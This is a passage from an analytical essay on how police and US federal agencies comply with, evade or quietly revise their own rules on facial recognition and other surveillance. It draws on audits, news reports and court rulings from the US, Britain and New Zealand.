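In January 2025, the Post counted eight known wrongful arrests, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* later listed at least 14. Defendants can challenge an uncorroborated match only if they learn about it, and police often don't tell them, so judges see fewer of these arrests than they might. Miami police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*,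 and only 7% of those arrested learned that police had used the technology. An earlier Post investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and also found that police often didn't tell defendants.

### Using someone else's system

The Williams case also raised the question of where the match came from. The NYPD forbids comparing a face with photographs outside its own database without special approval. Public defenders at the Legal Aid Society described the case records in a letter to the department's inspector general, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). The unit that normally runs searches had reported no match. A few hours later, the detective uploaded a possible match that, according to the records, came from the Special Activities Unit,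 part of the Intelligence Division.

The defenders didn't know how this unit had succeeded where the first had failed. It might have altered the image or searched a different set of photographs. They had reason to believe that the unit sometimes used the database of a regional drug-enforcement programme, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had approved this. The letter therefore establishes that a second route existed, but not whether using it in the Williams case broke the rule.

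A stronger example dates from June 2024, when a fire marshal told an NYPD detective by email that he had run a suspect's photograph through the fire department's facial recognition system. He offered to get the man's driving licence picture if the detective could supply a name. The detective sent one, and the marshal replied "Bingo". The judge said the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". The Legal Aid Society is also suing the fire department for its records, according to the society's *LAS Demands Ban on NYPD's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

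No published finding has settled the matter. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) lists the office's reports to the end of 2025, and none addresses the letter. The inspector general may still have opened an inquiry, because the list of open inquiries includes only those at least six months old, and one opened after the letter would have been about four months old at most. The office is also short of staff. Hoodline (2026) reports that it has about 10, compared with as many as 37 in 2017.

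The inspector general audits the NYPD's surveillance policies every year under a city law, but much of that work checks whether the policies disclose enough. In the first of these audits, the New York City Department of Investigation found that the NYPD had largely complied with the disclosure law, but recommended fuller policies. The NYPD rejected several of the recommendations, including one on written guidance for altering probe images. It adopted that one more than three years later, in February 2026, when it rewrote its policies to comply with a stricter version of the law passed by the city council.

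The same rewrite appears to have tightened the rule on outside databases. The 2023 text let any one of three senior officials approve an exception. The 2026 text joins their titles with "and" instead of "or", so all three must agree if the NYPD applies it literally. But the change wouldn't stop a fire marshal from running a search as a favour to a detective, who wouldn't need to ask for approval.

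Milwaukee police used facial recognition through nearby departments without a standard operating procedure. Officials disclosed this in February 2026 at a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission on whether the department should acquire the technology. Members of the public had come expecting to see a draft policy. Officials said investigators had used the technology only in criminal investigations, but they had no evidence to support this, according to Biometric Update's *Milwaukee police sink efforts to contract facial recognition with unsanctioned use*. By the next morning the department had imposed a moratorium, and it abandoned its plan to buy a system.

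Milwaukee's police gave up a facial recognition tool that they described as useful, which was a real loss to them. But they did so after a public disclosure and a commissioner's call for a moratorium, so the decision is stronger evidence of the effect of exposure than of the strength of a rule. The moratorium is also a self-written rule, and without neighbouring forces' logs it will be hard to tell whether detectives stop asking those forces for help.

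### New Orleans: a law with the same weakness

Having elected officials write the rule does not guarantee that police will follow it. Police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly got around local bans on facial recognition by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches, according to the Post's summary of its findings on the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* page.

New Orleans has the best-documented case. In July 2022 its city council passed an ordinance that limited facial recognition to investigations of violent crime and missing persons, and banned using it to track people in public places. An investigator had to exhaust other methods and get a supervisor's permission. The supervisor would then send the image to a state centre, where several analysts had to agree on a match before the police received it.

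From 2023, officers also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with access to more than 5,000 cameras in the city. Its software scanned faces for people on a watchlist and sent their names and locations to officers' phones. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, the arrangement ran for about two years without a formal contract. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after a captain raised concerns. By then The Washington Post had been asking for records for about two months.

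Officers made only 19 facial recognition requests under the official procedure in 2023, and one produced a match that assisted investigators. Several investigators told federal auditors that the delays and poor results made them reluctant to ask again. Project NOLA's alerts reached officers' phones immediately, which gave detectives an obvious reason to prefer them. The auditors were examining the formal requests and didn't mention Project NOLA in their report.

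The ordinance also let police use facial recognition evidence that an outside party volunteered. Project NOLA's director said Kirkpatrick had assured him that the alerts complied with city policy. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the ban on tracking people in public, but officers could cite it to justify using the alerts. After pausing the alerts, Kirkpatrick supported changing the ordinance so that the city could run live facial recognition itself, with limits such as a ban on identifying protesters.

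A statute makes a limit harder to change, because the police can't repeal it on their own, but it doesn't make breaches easier to detect. New Orleans fits the earlier model's prediction of drift when a rule is hard to change and easy to evade.

### Searches with a false or missing reason

Most policies require an officer to give a reason for each search, usually by entering a case number, but a case number is weak evidence that the search was legitimate. In March 2024, police in Evansville, Indiana, were reviewing their use of Clearview AI before renewing the contract when they noticed that one officer ran far more searches than his caseload could explain. Many of his images came from social media, while officers investigating crimes more often search stills from security cameras.

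Between April and December 2023, an Evansville police officer entered the number of a real incident to disguise searches for people who had nothing to do with it. The police chief believed he was using the software for "social purposes". The officer served a 21-day unpaid suspension and later resigned, according to American City and County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer's 'misuse' of AI software*. The department kept the software and promised to audit its use every quarter.

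The Evansville case is the clearest case of a police department detecting and punishing a breach of its own rules. It also shows a weakness in the Los Angeles method. The tests there showed that each form had a case number, and the department's own inspectors confirmed that the number belonged to a real case. The Evansville officer's searches would have passed both checks. His department caught him because someone compared the number of searches he ran with his work output. An officer who misused the system once a month would probably have escaped notice.

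FORTHE's *'This Doesn't Look Good'* reports that police in Long Beach, California, ran more than a thousand facial recognition searches without indicating any suspected criminal activity. Most of the log entries for these searches referred only to the 2020 demonstration over the murder of George Floyd. Some of the searches may have concerned crimes committed during the protest, but the entries don't distinguish them from searches for people who were only marching. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department held the log and released it in response to a 16-month-old public records request.

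### Britain's regulator and New Zealand's missing checks

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an outside body with legal powers to enforce data protection law, audits British police forces against that law. Its audits are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a force followed its own policy, but they cover many of the same subjects as those policies, such as training, record-keeping and the source of images.

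In August 2026 the ICO published its audit findings on five forces in England and Wales. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that it made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The auditors wanted clearer senior responsibility, better records of where personal information came from and where it went, and more checks for inaccuracy and bias. They also found that forces needed to make sure that images used in searches after the event came from appropriate sources, a point that inspectors in Los Angeles had been unable to check.

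*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when running searches after the event. One likely reason is that live scanning takes place in the street, where campaigners and journalists can watch, while an officer can run a search from a desk without anyone outside the force knowing. If so, police may be more careful with the use that attracts more public controversy.

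Essex Police had already paused live facial recognition before its audit because it had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing a tool it wanted to use is better evidence of self-restraint than completing a form, although the threat of an outside audit may have influenced the decision.

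The ICO's access has limits too. In late November 2025 it learned of a historical bias in the algorithm that police across the UK used to search faces on the national database. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner complained that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. An auditor that relies on such contact can miss problems those bodies already know about.

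New Zealand's police introduced their facial recognition system before the checks on it were in place. A privacy assessment in early 2022 made seven recommendations, including regular audits and a governance group to oversee the system, and warned that outsiders might otherwise see the police as "cavalier". In early 2023, about a year after the launch, police headquarters told the NZ Herald that formal audits were still being developed and the governance group didn't exist. The unit's manager was carrying out occasional audits, but the police didn't publish the results.

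On two recent occasions, officers had falsely recorded cars as stolen so that they could use a number plate system to track people linked to the cars. As in Evansville, a false entry made an improper search appear to have an official purpose. The Herald's account does not show that anyone misused the facial recognition system in this way, but without regular audits the police had little basis for ruling it out.

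### What auditors can miss

A log can be complete and honest about the searches it contains while the important ones happen elsewhere. Each way around a policy tends to defeat a particular kind of check:

| How practice departs from the policy | Check that would miss it | Check that could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowing another agency's system | Sampling the force's own search log | Comparing the other agency's log with the force's case files |
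| Searching for a private or improper purpose | Confirming that each case number is real | Comparing the person in the image with the people in the case |
| Arresting without corroboration | Confirming that the search form is complete | Reading the arrest file for evidence gathered independently of the match |
| Leaving no record | Any sample of recorded searches | Starting with arrests and asking how police first identified the suspect |

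The checks in the right-hand column take far more work. An inspector can go through a stack of forms in an afternoon, but for an arrest file they must work out which evidence came before the match and whether the match influenced the rest. Even then, a police report may not show that a search was run. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified", without explaining how.

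Sampling from arrests would also miss searches that led to no arrest, such as when an officer looks up a neighbour or a protester and takes no official action. The best evidence of those searches is a log that the officer can't edit, preferably one that another organisation holds.

The departments that auditors examine may not be typical. The Washington Post had usable records from only 23 of its 75 departments, and it found uncorroborated arrests in 15 of those. If the other 8 really had none, the total among all 75 could be anywhere from 15 departments (20%), if none of the 52 without usable records made such arrests, to 67 (89%), if all of them did. The finding is strong evidence that the problem is widespread, but it gives only a weak indication of its exact extent.

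The bias could make the known cases better or worse than average. A department that keeps good records and trusts its officers has less to fear from releasing its files, which would make the audited forces better than average. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's ICO agreed the scope of its first police facial recognition audit with the two forces beforehand, which may have kept awkward subjects out. But journalists and defence lawyers look for failures, so their cases are likely to be worse than average. Milwaukee's police department might have escaped both kinds of scrutiny because it had no policy to audit and could produce no records of how its officers had used the technology.

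## Audits of US federal agencies that wrote their own surveillance rules

Large federal departments have inspectors general. Most American cities don't have one for their police, though Los Angeles and New York do. An inspector general can demand files and reports to Congress as well as to the head of the department, so federal agencies are more likely than most police forces to be caught breaking their own rules. But inspectors general can't enforce rules. They recommend changes, and the agency decides whether to make them.

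### The FBI's guidelines

In the mid-1970s, Senate investigators documented how the FBI had spied on, infiltrated and tried to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups. Congress began to consider a charter, a statute defining what the bureau could investigate. During that debate, in 1976, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that limited investigations of domestic political groups. A charter bill followed in 1979 but never passed. Later attorneys general have kept the guidelines and rewritten them.

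The FBI can't amend these rules itself, but the attorney general, who heads the Justice Department and oversees the bureau, can change them without a vote in Congress.

| Year and attorney general | What came before | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976, Levi | Exposure of FBI spying on political groups | A full investigation of a domestic group required specific facts pointing to violence and a federal crime |
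| 1983, Smith | An armed robbery by left-wing radicals in 1981, and Senate hearings critical of Levi's rules | A "reasonable indication" of a violent criminal enterprise was enough, and advocating crime could justify an investigation |
| 2002, Ashcroft | The attacks of September 11, 2001 | Agents could attend public events and search the web for signs of terrorism without a lead, and preliminary inquiries could run for 180 days instead of 90 |
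| 2008, Mukasey | The FBI's shift towards preventing attacks | Agents could open an "assessment" without any factual basis for suspicion, and could use informants and physical surveillance in it |

The revisions in 1983, 2002 and 2008 all made it easier for the FBI to start looking into someone. Some limits survived, including the ban on investigating people solely for lawful speech. The 2008 text also added a requirement that the FBI notify Justice Department lawyers when it opened a full or preliminary investigation involving a politician, a journalist or a religious or political organisation. The requirement did not cover assessments, where agents had gained the most freedom.

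Rules on informants, by contrast, became stricter for a time. Attorney General Janet Reno revised them in January 2001 after it emerged that FBI agents in Boston had protected gangsters who were committing murders while working as informants. Whether a revision tightened or loosened the rules depended heavily on whether the most recent failure was a scandal over the FBI's own conduct or an attack it had failed to prevent.

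The attorneys general made these revisions openly, publishing the new texts and defending them. When Smith loosened the rules in 1983, the charter bill had been dead for about three years. Weakening them in 1977 would have given Congress a reason to legislate, but Smith ran much less of that risk.

### The 2005 audit of the FBI

*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, is the most thorough review of whether agents followed the guidelines. Inspectors sampled files from selected field offices and checked them against each requirement.

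Inspectors found at least one violation in 87% of the 120 informant files they sampled, or about 104 files, according to the newspaper report *FBI Agents Often Break Informant Rules*. Some violations were serious, such as cases in which informants allegedly took part in illegal activity without proper permission or oversight. The inspectors also examined 83 undercover operations and 46 preliminary inquiries. About 90% of the undercover operations were in order, compared with 13% of the informant files.

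The 87% figure is the share of informant files with at least one violation, and each file has to meet many requirements. If there were 20 requirements and agents met each one 90% of the time, with lapses independent of one another, 88% of files would still contain a violation (1 − 0.9²⁰). The audit is therefore compatible with agents following most of the rules most of the time, but also with agents ignoring a few important rules altogether.

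In its reply, the FBI (2005) said the inspectors had found it "generally compliant" with the guidelines as a whole, and described the informant problems as "administrative non-compliance". That phrase is reasonable for a late form, but not for a crime committed without authorisation.

The Inspector General's chapter on enforcement lists several internal checks at the FBI: an inspection division, a disciplinary process, and two committees of FBI and Justice Department officials that approved certain undercover operations and informants. One plausible reason for the better record of undercover operations is that sensitive ones needed approval from outside the field office before they began. Agents managed most informants locally, and an inspector might not read an informant's file for years.

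The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines Regarding the Use of FBI Confidential Human Sources* (2006) then replaced the 2002 informant rules for the FBI and covered informants in all of the bureau's investigative programmes. The department made the change after the inspector general exposed the violations, but the attorney general still decided how to respond. In 2008 Attorney General Mukasey used the same freedom to remove the need for a factual basis at the earliest stage of an investigation, so an auditor could no longer find a violation when an agent lacked grounds for suspicion at that stage.

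### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it. The operator can then find a particular phone or identify the phones in an area, including those of people who have nothing to do with the case. For years federal agents usually asked a judge only for a pen register order, which originally covered devices that record dialled numbers. To get one, the government only has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation.

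After pressure from Congress and the press, the Justice Department adopted a stricter policy in September 2015, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) followed in October. Both policies required a search warrant based on probable cause, with exceptions for emergencies and a few other circumstances. They also barred agents from using the devices to collect the content of calls and messages, and set deadlines for deleting data. An agent looking for a known phone had to delete all the data as soon as the phone was located, and at least once a day.

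Seven years later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (2023) reported on how the Secret Service and the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the devices. According to HSToday, a trade publication, agents had obtained the required search warrants in the cases the inspectors reviewed. The lapses came in emergencies, when agents didn't always get a pen register order. The policy excused them from getting a warrant in an emergency, but as EFF, a digital rights group, explained, both the policy and the statute still required the order.

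Agents obtained the warrants that the policy had added but sometimes skipped an order that Congress had required since the 1980s. This suggests that a statute is not always a stronger restraint than an agency's own policy.

The difference in penalties may explain it. The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says* covers 2020 and 2021. By then, several courts had ruled that using a simulator without a warrant could violate the Constitution, so prosecutors risked losing their evidence. Courts generally don't exclude evidence because a pen register order is missing. Stopping for paperwork is also riskier in an emergency.

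The inspectors also found that ICE had not followed the department's privacy rules for these devices, and they made six recommendations. The report was marked "Law Enforcement Sensitive", and the public version was redacted and came out more than a year after the period it covered. Outsiders can't work out from it what share of all emergency uses went ahead without agents getting the order.

Agents could also get location data without a cell-site simulator, by buying records of where phones had been from companies that collect them through ordinary apps. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE and the Secret Service had bought and used such data without following the department's privacy policies. A federal statute, the E-Government Act, required them to complete a privacy assessment before buying. The 2015 policy covered only simulators,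 so an agency could obey it and still buy some of the same information.

### Federal facial recognition before 2023

GAO, Congress's auditor, found in June 2021 that federal agencies often didn't know which facial recognition systems their staff were using. It surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen reported using systems owned by someone outside the federal government, such as a state police force or the company Clearview AI. Thirteen of them were not tracking which of these systems their staff used. The exception was ICE, which was drawing up a list of systems its staff could use. One agency told GAO that its employees used no outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one.

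These agencies could hardly enforce a policy on searches they didn't know about. GAO found the searches only because it asked and the agency checked.

In September 2023 GAO reported on seven agencies in the Justice Department and DHS that had used outside facial recognition services. Between October 2019 and March 2022, the agencies ran about 60,000 searches without requiring any training. These were nearly all the searches GAO could count. Two of the seven had introduced a training requirement by April 2023. The FBI had told its internal reviewers that certain staff had to be trained before using one service, but it only recommended the training. Of the 196 FBI staff who had used that service, 10 had completed the training.

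This is a clear case of drift, and breaking the rule had few consequences. Nobody lost a case because an analyst had skipped a course, and the reviewers who had relied on the FBI's assurance didn't check the attendance records.

### The Homeland Security directive

DHS adopted the broadest federal rule on facial recognition that same month. Directive 026-11, dated September 11, 2023, covered every use of the technology in the department, including by ICE and CBP. According to the department's announcement, as published by NMNN (2023), DHS had to test its systems for bias, let US citizens opt out of some uses unrelated to law enforcement, and never take enforcement action based solely on a match. The directive also set up a process for reviewing new uses and barred using the technology for "wide-scale monitoring" or to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights.

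In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer, Eric Hysen, called the directive's requirements the most stringent of any federal agency, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. Donald Trump took office that month, and within weeks the directive had disappeared from the department's website.

DHS did not announce the removal, which became known because people outside the department had saved copies of the page. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three individuals sued DHS in July, and their *Complaint* (2026) uses web archives to date the removal to between February 14 and 19, 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* also records that the text was online on February 14 and was gone shortly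 afterwards.

Whether DHS rescinded the directive is less certain. EPIC alleges that it did, but infers this from the missing page and from how agents have behaved since. Its lawyers would probably have cited a rescission order if they had found one. The state of Illinois and the city of Chicago make a similar allegation in a separate suit. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that DHS officials called the removal routine website maintenance. Its *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that the department was later unable to confirm the directive's status. DHS has published no replacement devoted to facial recognition.

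The public documents therefore show that DHS withdrew the text from view, but not that it formally cancelled the rule. I think DHS probably did rescind it, in substance if not on paper, because a department that still wanted its agents to follow the directive could have settled the question by putting it back online. If DHS cancelled the directive in February 2025, this was the most complete kind of quiet revision. If the directive is still in force, any later breach is drift, and the department has hidden the text people would need to identify one.

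EPIC alleges that DHS rescinded a second policy at almost the same time. Since March 2016, that policy had limited the personal information that the department's mobile apps could collect and required a documented justification for collecting it. The DHS website has labelled the policy "archived content" since about February 25, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*. The policy had remained in place throughout Trump's first term, so a new administration doesn't automatically drop its predecessor's rules. By 2025, though, the policy had become inconvenient because the department was about to put a face-scanning app on agents' phones.

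### Mobile Fortify

With an app called Mobile Fortify, an ICE agent can point a phone at someone's face and search government databases for a match. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app in June 2025, drawing on leaked emails. The system behind it normally photographs travellers as they enter or leave the country, but ICE was using it on the street.

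An internal DHS document obtained for 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App* showed that people could not decline a scan and that the department would keep the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Agents had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion face images.

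Would this have broken the 2023 directive? The answer differs from clause to clause:

- Refusing an opt-out probably would not, because the directive gave citizens that right only for some uses outside law enforcement.
- Detaining someone on a match alone would have. EPIC (2025) and other groups cited this clause in a letter objecting to ICE's use of the app. Proving a breach requires knowing what else the agent relied on, which is the same gap that auditors of local police ran into.
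- Scanning protesters because they were protesting would have. EPIC's plaintiffs say that agents photographed them while they were peacefully observing immigration operations, and that a Border Patrol agent told one of them he had "facial recognition". No court has yet ruled on these claims.
- Whether 100,000 scans amount to "wide-scale monitoring" is open to argument, since the directive set no number.

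The directive also required a review before new uses began. According to records WIRED examined, DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing the department-wide limits on facial recognition. This order of events is the strongest evidence that the limits mattered, because officials had no need to take a document off the website if it didn't constrain them, but it doesn't prove that anyone removed the limits for this app.

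ICE has since planned to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already had access to ICE's technology by June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). A city may therefore write a careful policy for its own facial recognition system while its officers carry a federal app governed by whatever federal rules now apply.

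### A ban with a waiver

One relevant limit remains on paper in a separate DHS directive, 139-08, which covers artificial intelligence in general and which the department revised in September 2026. The revision keeps, with minimal changes, a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. But Wilkinson (2026), who compared the two versions in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reported that the revision adds a clause allowing the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the bans.

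A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The written terms of the New York police exception described earlier are stricter, since it covers only one case at a time.

DHS released the new text without an announcement, about a month after it took effect. A smaller change affected the chief privacy officer, who used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now only has to ensure that it "complies" with them. The earlier wording gave the officer grounds to object to a lawful system that left people with less privacy.

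A $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September may soon test the ban. The company's services would enable ICE to monitor a million people and flag possible crimes before they happen. ICE told Wilkinson that it would assess any use of AI under the contract against the directive. If ICE concludes that the work breaks the ban, either it will have to limit a system it has already agreed to pay for or the chief AI officer will have to sign a waiver, and outsiders might not learn which happened.

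### The agencies' case for flexibility

Agencies have a serious argument for writing these rules themselves, which is that they can change them without waiting for Congress. Before 2002, an FBI agent without a lead could not browse public websites for signs of a terrorist plot, although any member of the public could. After September 11, Attorney General John Ashcroft thought this restriction absurd and changed it by order. A statute written in 1979 would not have covered web searches, phone location data or face matching, and Congress has a poor record of updating surveillance law on time.

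Emergencies strengthen the argument. A cell-site simulator can find a kidnapped child, who could die if a rule delays the search until someone signs a form. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), which DHS, DOJ and the White House science office (OSTP) wrote under the previous administration, called biometrics "an important, and often critical, tool" for law enforcement, so agencies valued these tools before Trump returned to office. His administration's defence of its immigration operations is broader. When Illinois and Chicago sued over them, a DHS spokesperson called the suit "baseless" and said that enforcing federal law was a clear federal responsibility, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois, Chicago Sue Over ‘Menacing’ Immigration Tactics*.

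I find this a persuasive reason to let agencies amend their rules, but not to let them do so without announcing it. Ashcroft changed the FBI's guidelines in public, so Congress and the press could argue with him about the result. DHS could have announced that the 2023 directive was too strict for immigration enforcement and published a looser one. It could also limit waivers to 30 days and send each one to the inspector general, which would still leave room for emergencies.

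When an agency withdraws a rule, auditors also lose a standard for judging its conduct. In 2024 an inspector could have compared an ICE search with the directive and reported a breach. For a search in 2026, the inspector would first have to establish whether the directive still applied and, under the AI directive, whether anyone had waived the relevant clause. Statutes are harder to remove than agency rules. EPIC's lawsuit relies on the Privacy Act, a 1974 law that restricts the records federal agencies may keep about people's political activity, as well as on the First Amendment and a ban on arbitrary agency decisions.

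## What courts and settlements did to police policies

EPIC's lawyers had a practical reason to rely on statutes and the Constitution. American courts sometimes hold an agency to its own rules, but they rarely throw out evidence because investigators broke them.

### An agency's own rules in American courts

The principle that an agency must follow its own regulations comes from *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1954. Joseph Accardi, an Italian immigrant who had entered the country without a visa, asked the government to suspend his deportation. Justice Department regulations gave the decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which was supposed to use its own judgement. Accardi said that the attorney general had already circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included him. The Court held that the attorney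 general could rewrite the regulations, but couldn't dictate the board's decision while they remained in force.

Accardi won only a hearing on his allegation. He failed to prove it, and the Court upheld the decision against him the next year. But judges have since applied the Accardi doctrine to many federal agencies. Under it, an agency must follow its own rules until it repeals them, even if it is free to do so at any time.

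*United States v. Caceres* (1979) limited the doctrine in criminal cases. Alfredo Caceres offered a tax agent $500 to settle his audit favourably. The agent wore a hidden transmitter to later meetings so colleagues could record them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual required the Justice Department to approve such recordings in advance, except in emergencies. Officials used the emergency procedure for two of the meetings, but the lower courts found that the government's own scheduling had caused the urgency. The appeals court excluded both recordings from the trial.

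The Supreme Court allowed the recordings as evidence by seven votes to two. Neither the Constitution nor any statute required outside approval when one person in a conversation agreed to record it, so the agents had broken only the agency's own rule. They had tried in good faith to follow it, and Caceres hadn't relied on it when he chose to talk. Justice John Paul Stevens also argued that if courts excluded evidence whenever investigators broke an internal rule, agencies might write fewer and weaker rules. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that due process obliges the government to obey rules it adopts to protect individuals.

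Stevens's worry fits the earlier model of breach and amendment, but his solution left enforcement to the IRS, which could punish knowing violations itself. If an agency doesn't punish violations, an investigator who breaks the rule has little to fear.

A city police department's facial recognition policy helps a defendant even less, because *Accardi* concerns federal agencies. Even a state statute may not be enough. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed evidence from an arrest that state law hadn't authorised, because the officers had probable cause and so hadn't violated the Constitution. Someone arrested on an uncorroborated match can argue that the detectives lacked probable cause or ran an unfair line-up. The department's policy may help to show what a careful officer would have done, but breaking it is not enough to exclude the evidence under the federal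 Constitution.

### Bridges: a policy too vague to count as law

British courts give a police policy more legal weight. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with someone's private life only "in accordance with the law". A force's own policy can count as part of that law if the public can read it and it is precise enough to prevent officers from acting on a whim. A force with a vague policy can therefore act unlawfully even if its officers follow the policy.

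English courts also expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had unlawfully detained two foreign offenders awaiting deportation. The published policy favoured release, but officials were secretly refusing it in almost every case. The men won only £1 each in damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them anyway.

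Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, once while Christmas shopping and once at a protest. His legal challenge failed in the High Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully.

Holgate and Farbey's High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) later summarised that ruling. The Court of Appeal had accepted objective watchlist categories, such as people wanted on a warrant. But South Wales Police could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which might describe almost anyone who interested an officer. None of the force's documents gave criteria for choosing where to put the cameras.

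Bridges also won on equality law. According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, the court found that the police hadn't taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges held that this didn't relieve the police of their own duty to check.

He lost the argument that the scans were a disproportionate intrusion. The judges thought their effect on him was negligible, because the system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who didn't match, and that scanning thousands of other people didn't make the intrusion on each person more serious. So the force lost mainly because of how it had written and checked its rules, which it could fix without giving up the cameras.

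The Home Office then updated its code of practice on surveillance cameras, and in March 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on live facial recognition. The College told forces to set out who could go on a watchlist and how they would choose locations. The Court of Appeal had declined to prescribe either, so a force could include many categories of people and still comply, as long as it listed them clearly. London's current policy, for example, allows police to add a victim of serious crime if they need to find that person to advance an investigation.

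### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, replaced its policy during a lawsuit against it. On 23 February 2024, its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother. The brother was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. The officers who stopped Thompson doubted they had the right man, but they questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

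Three weeks later, the Met decided to review its policy. In May, Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met then asked to pause the case, admitting that some passages of the policy were unclear and might look more permissive than it intended. It published a new policy in September. Thompson and Carlo dropped their challenge to the old policy in a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, so no court ruled on the policy that applied when officers stopped him.

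They challenged the new policy instead. It allows live facial recognition for three purposes: policing hotspots for crime or missing people, protecting events and critical infrastructure, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places at a location. An authorising officer must refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would work. Under the policy, an alert alone shouldn't be sufficient grounds for an arrest.

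Thompson and Carlo argued that the hotspot rule still let the Met put cameras almost anywhere busy. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. A hexagon can qualify as a crime hotspot if it ranks in the top quarter of its policing district for crime, or for the rate at which crime is rising. The test is relative, so even the safest district always has hotspots. Since a hexagon can qualify on either measure, between 25% and 50% of hexagons should pass.

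Police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. One hexagon covers roughly 0.10 square kilometres, but a 300-metre margin on every side increases the area to about 0.75 square kilometres. The rule leaves a large part of the city eligible, even though the margins of clustered hotspots overlap and cameras can go only on the access routes within them.

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the case in April 2026. In their view, a broad power isn't arbitrary if rules determine how officers use it, and the Met's rules on purpose, watchlists and location together did that. They refused to admit a professor's analysis of how much of London the policy covered, because it didn't help answer that legal question. They also noted that Thompson and Carlo's lawyers, unlike Bridges's, had not named a specific missing safeguard.

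The judgment therefore shows that the policy's text is lawful, but provides little evidence of whether officers follow it. The Met's records for 2023 and 2024 showed watchlists of about 10,000 to 17,000 names, and some lists used in different places were exactly the same size. The claimants inferred that the Met was reusing lists instead of building one for each location. Holgate and Farbey agreed that the matching sizes were hard to explain as coincidence, but reached no conclusion about them because the case concerned the policy's wording, not its application.

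The Met's false alerts became rarer around the time of the new policy. From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts pointed to the wrong person. From then until the end of the year, the system produced 453 alerts and none was false. At the earlier rate, the Met would have expected nine or ten false alerts, so the drop is unlikely to be luck. But in July the Met had also raised the similarity score needed for an alert, from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64, which makes false alerts less likely. That technical change probably explains most of the drop.

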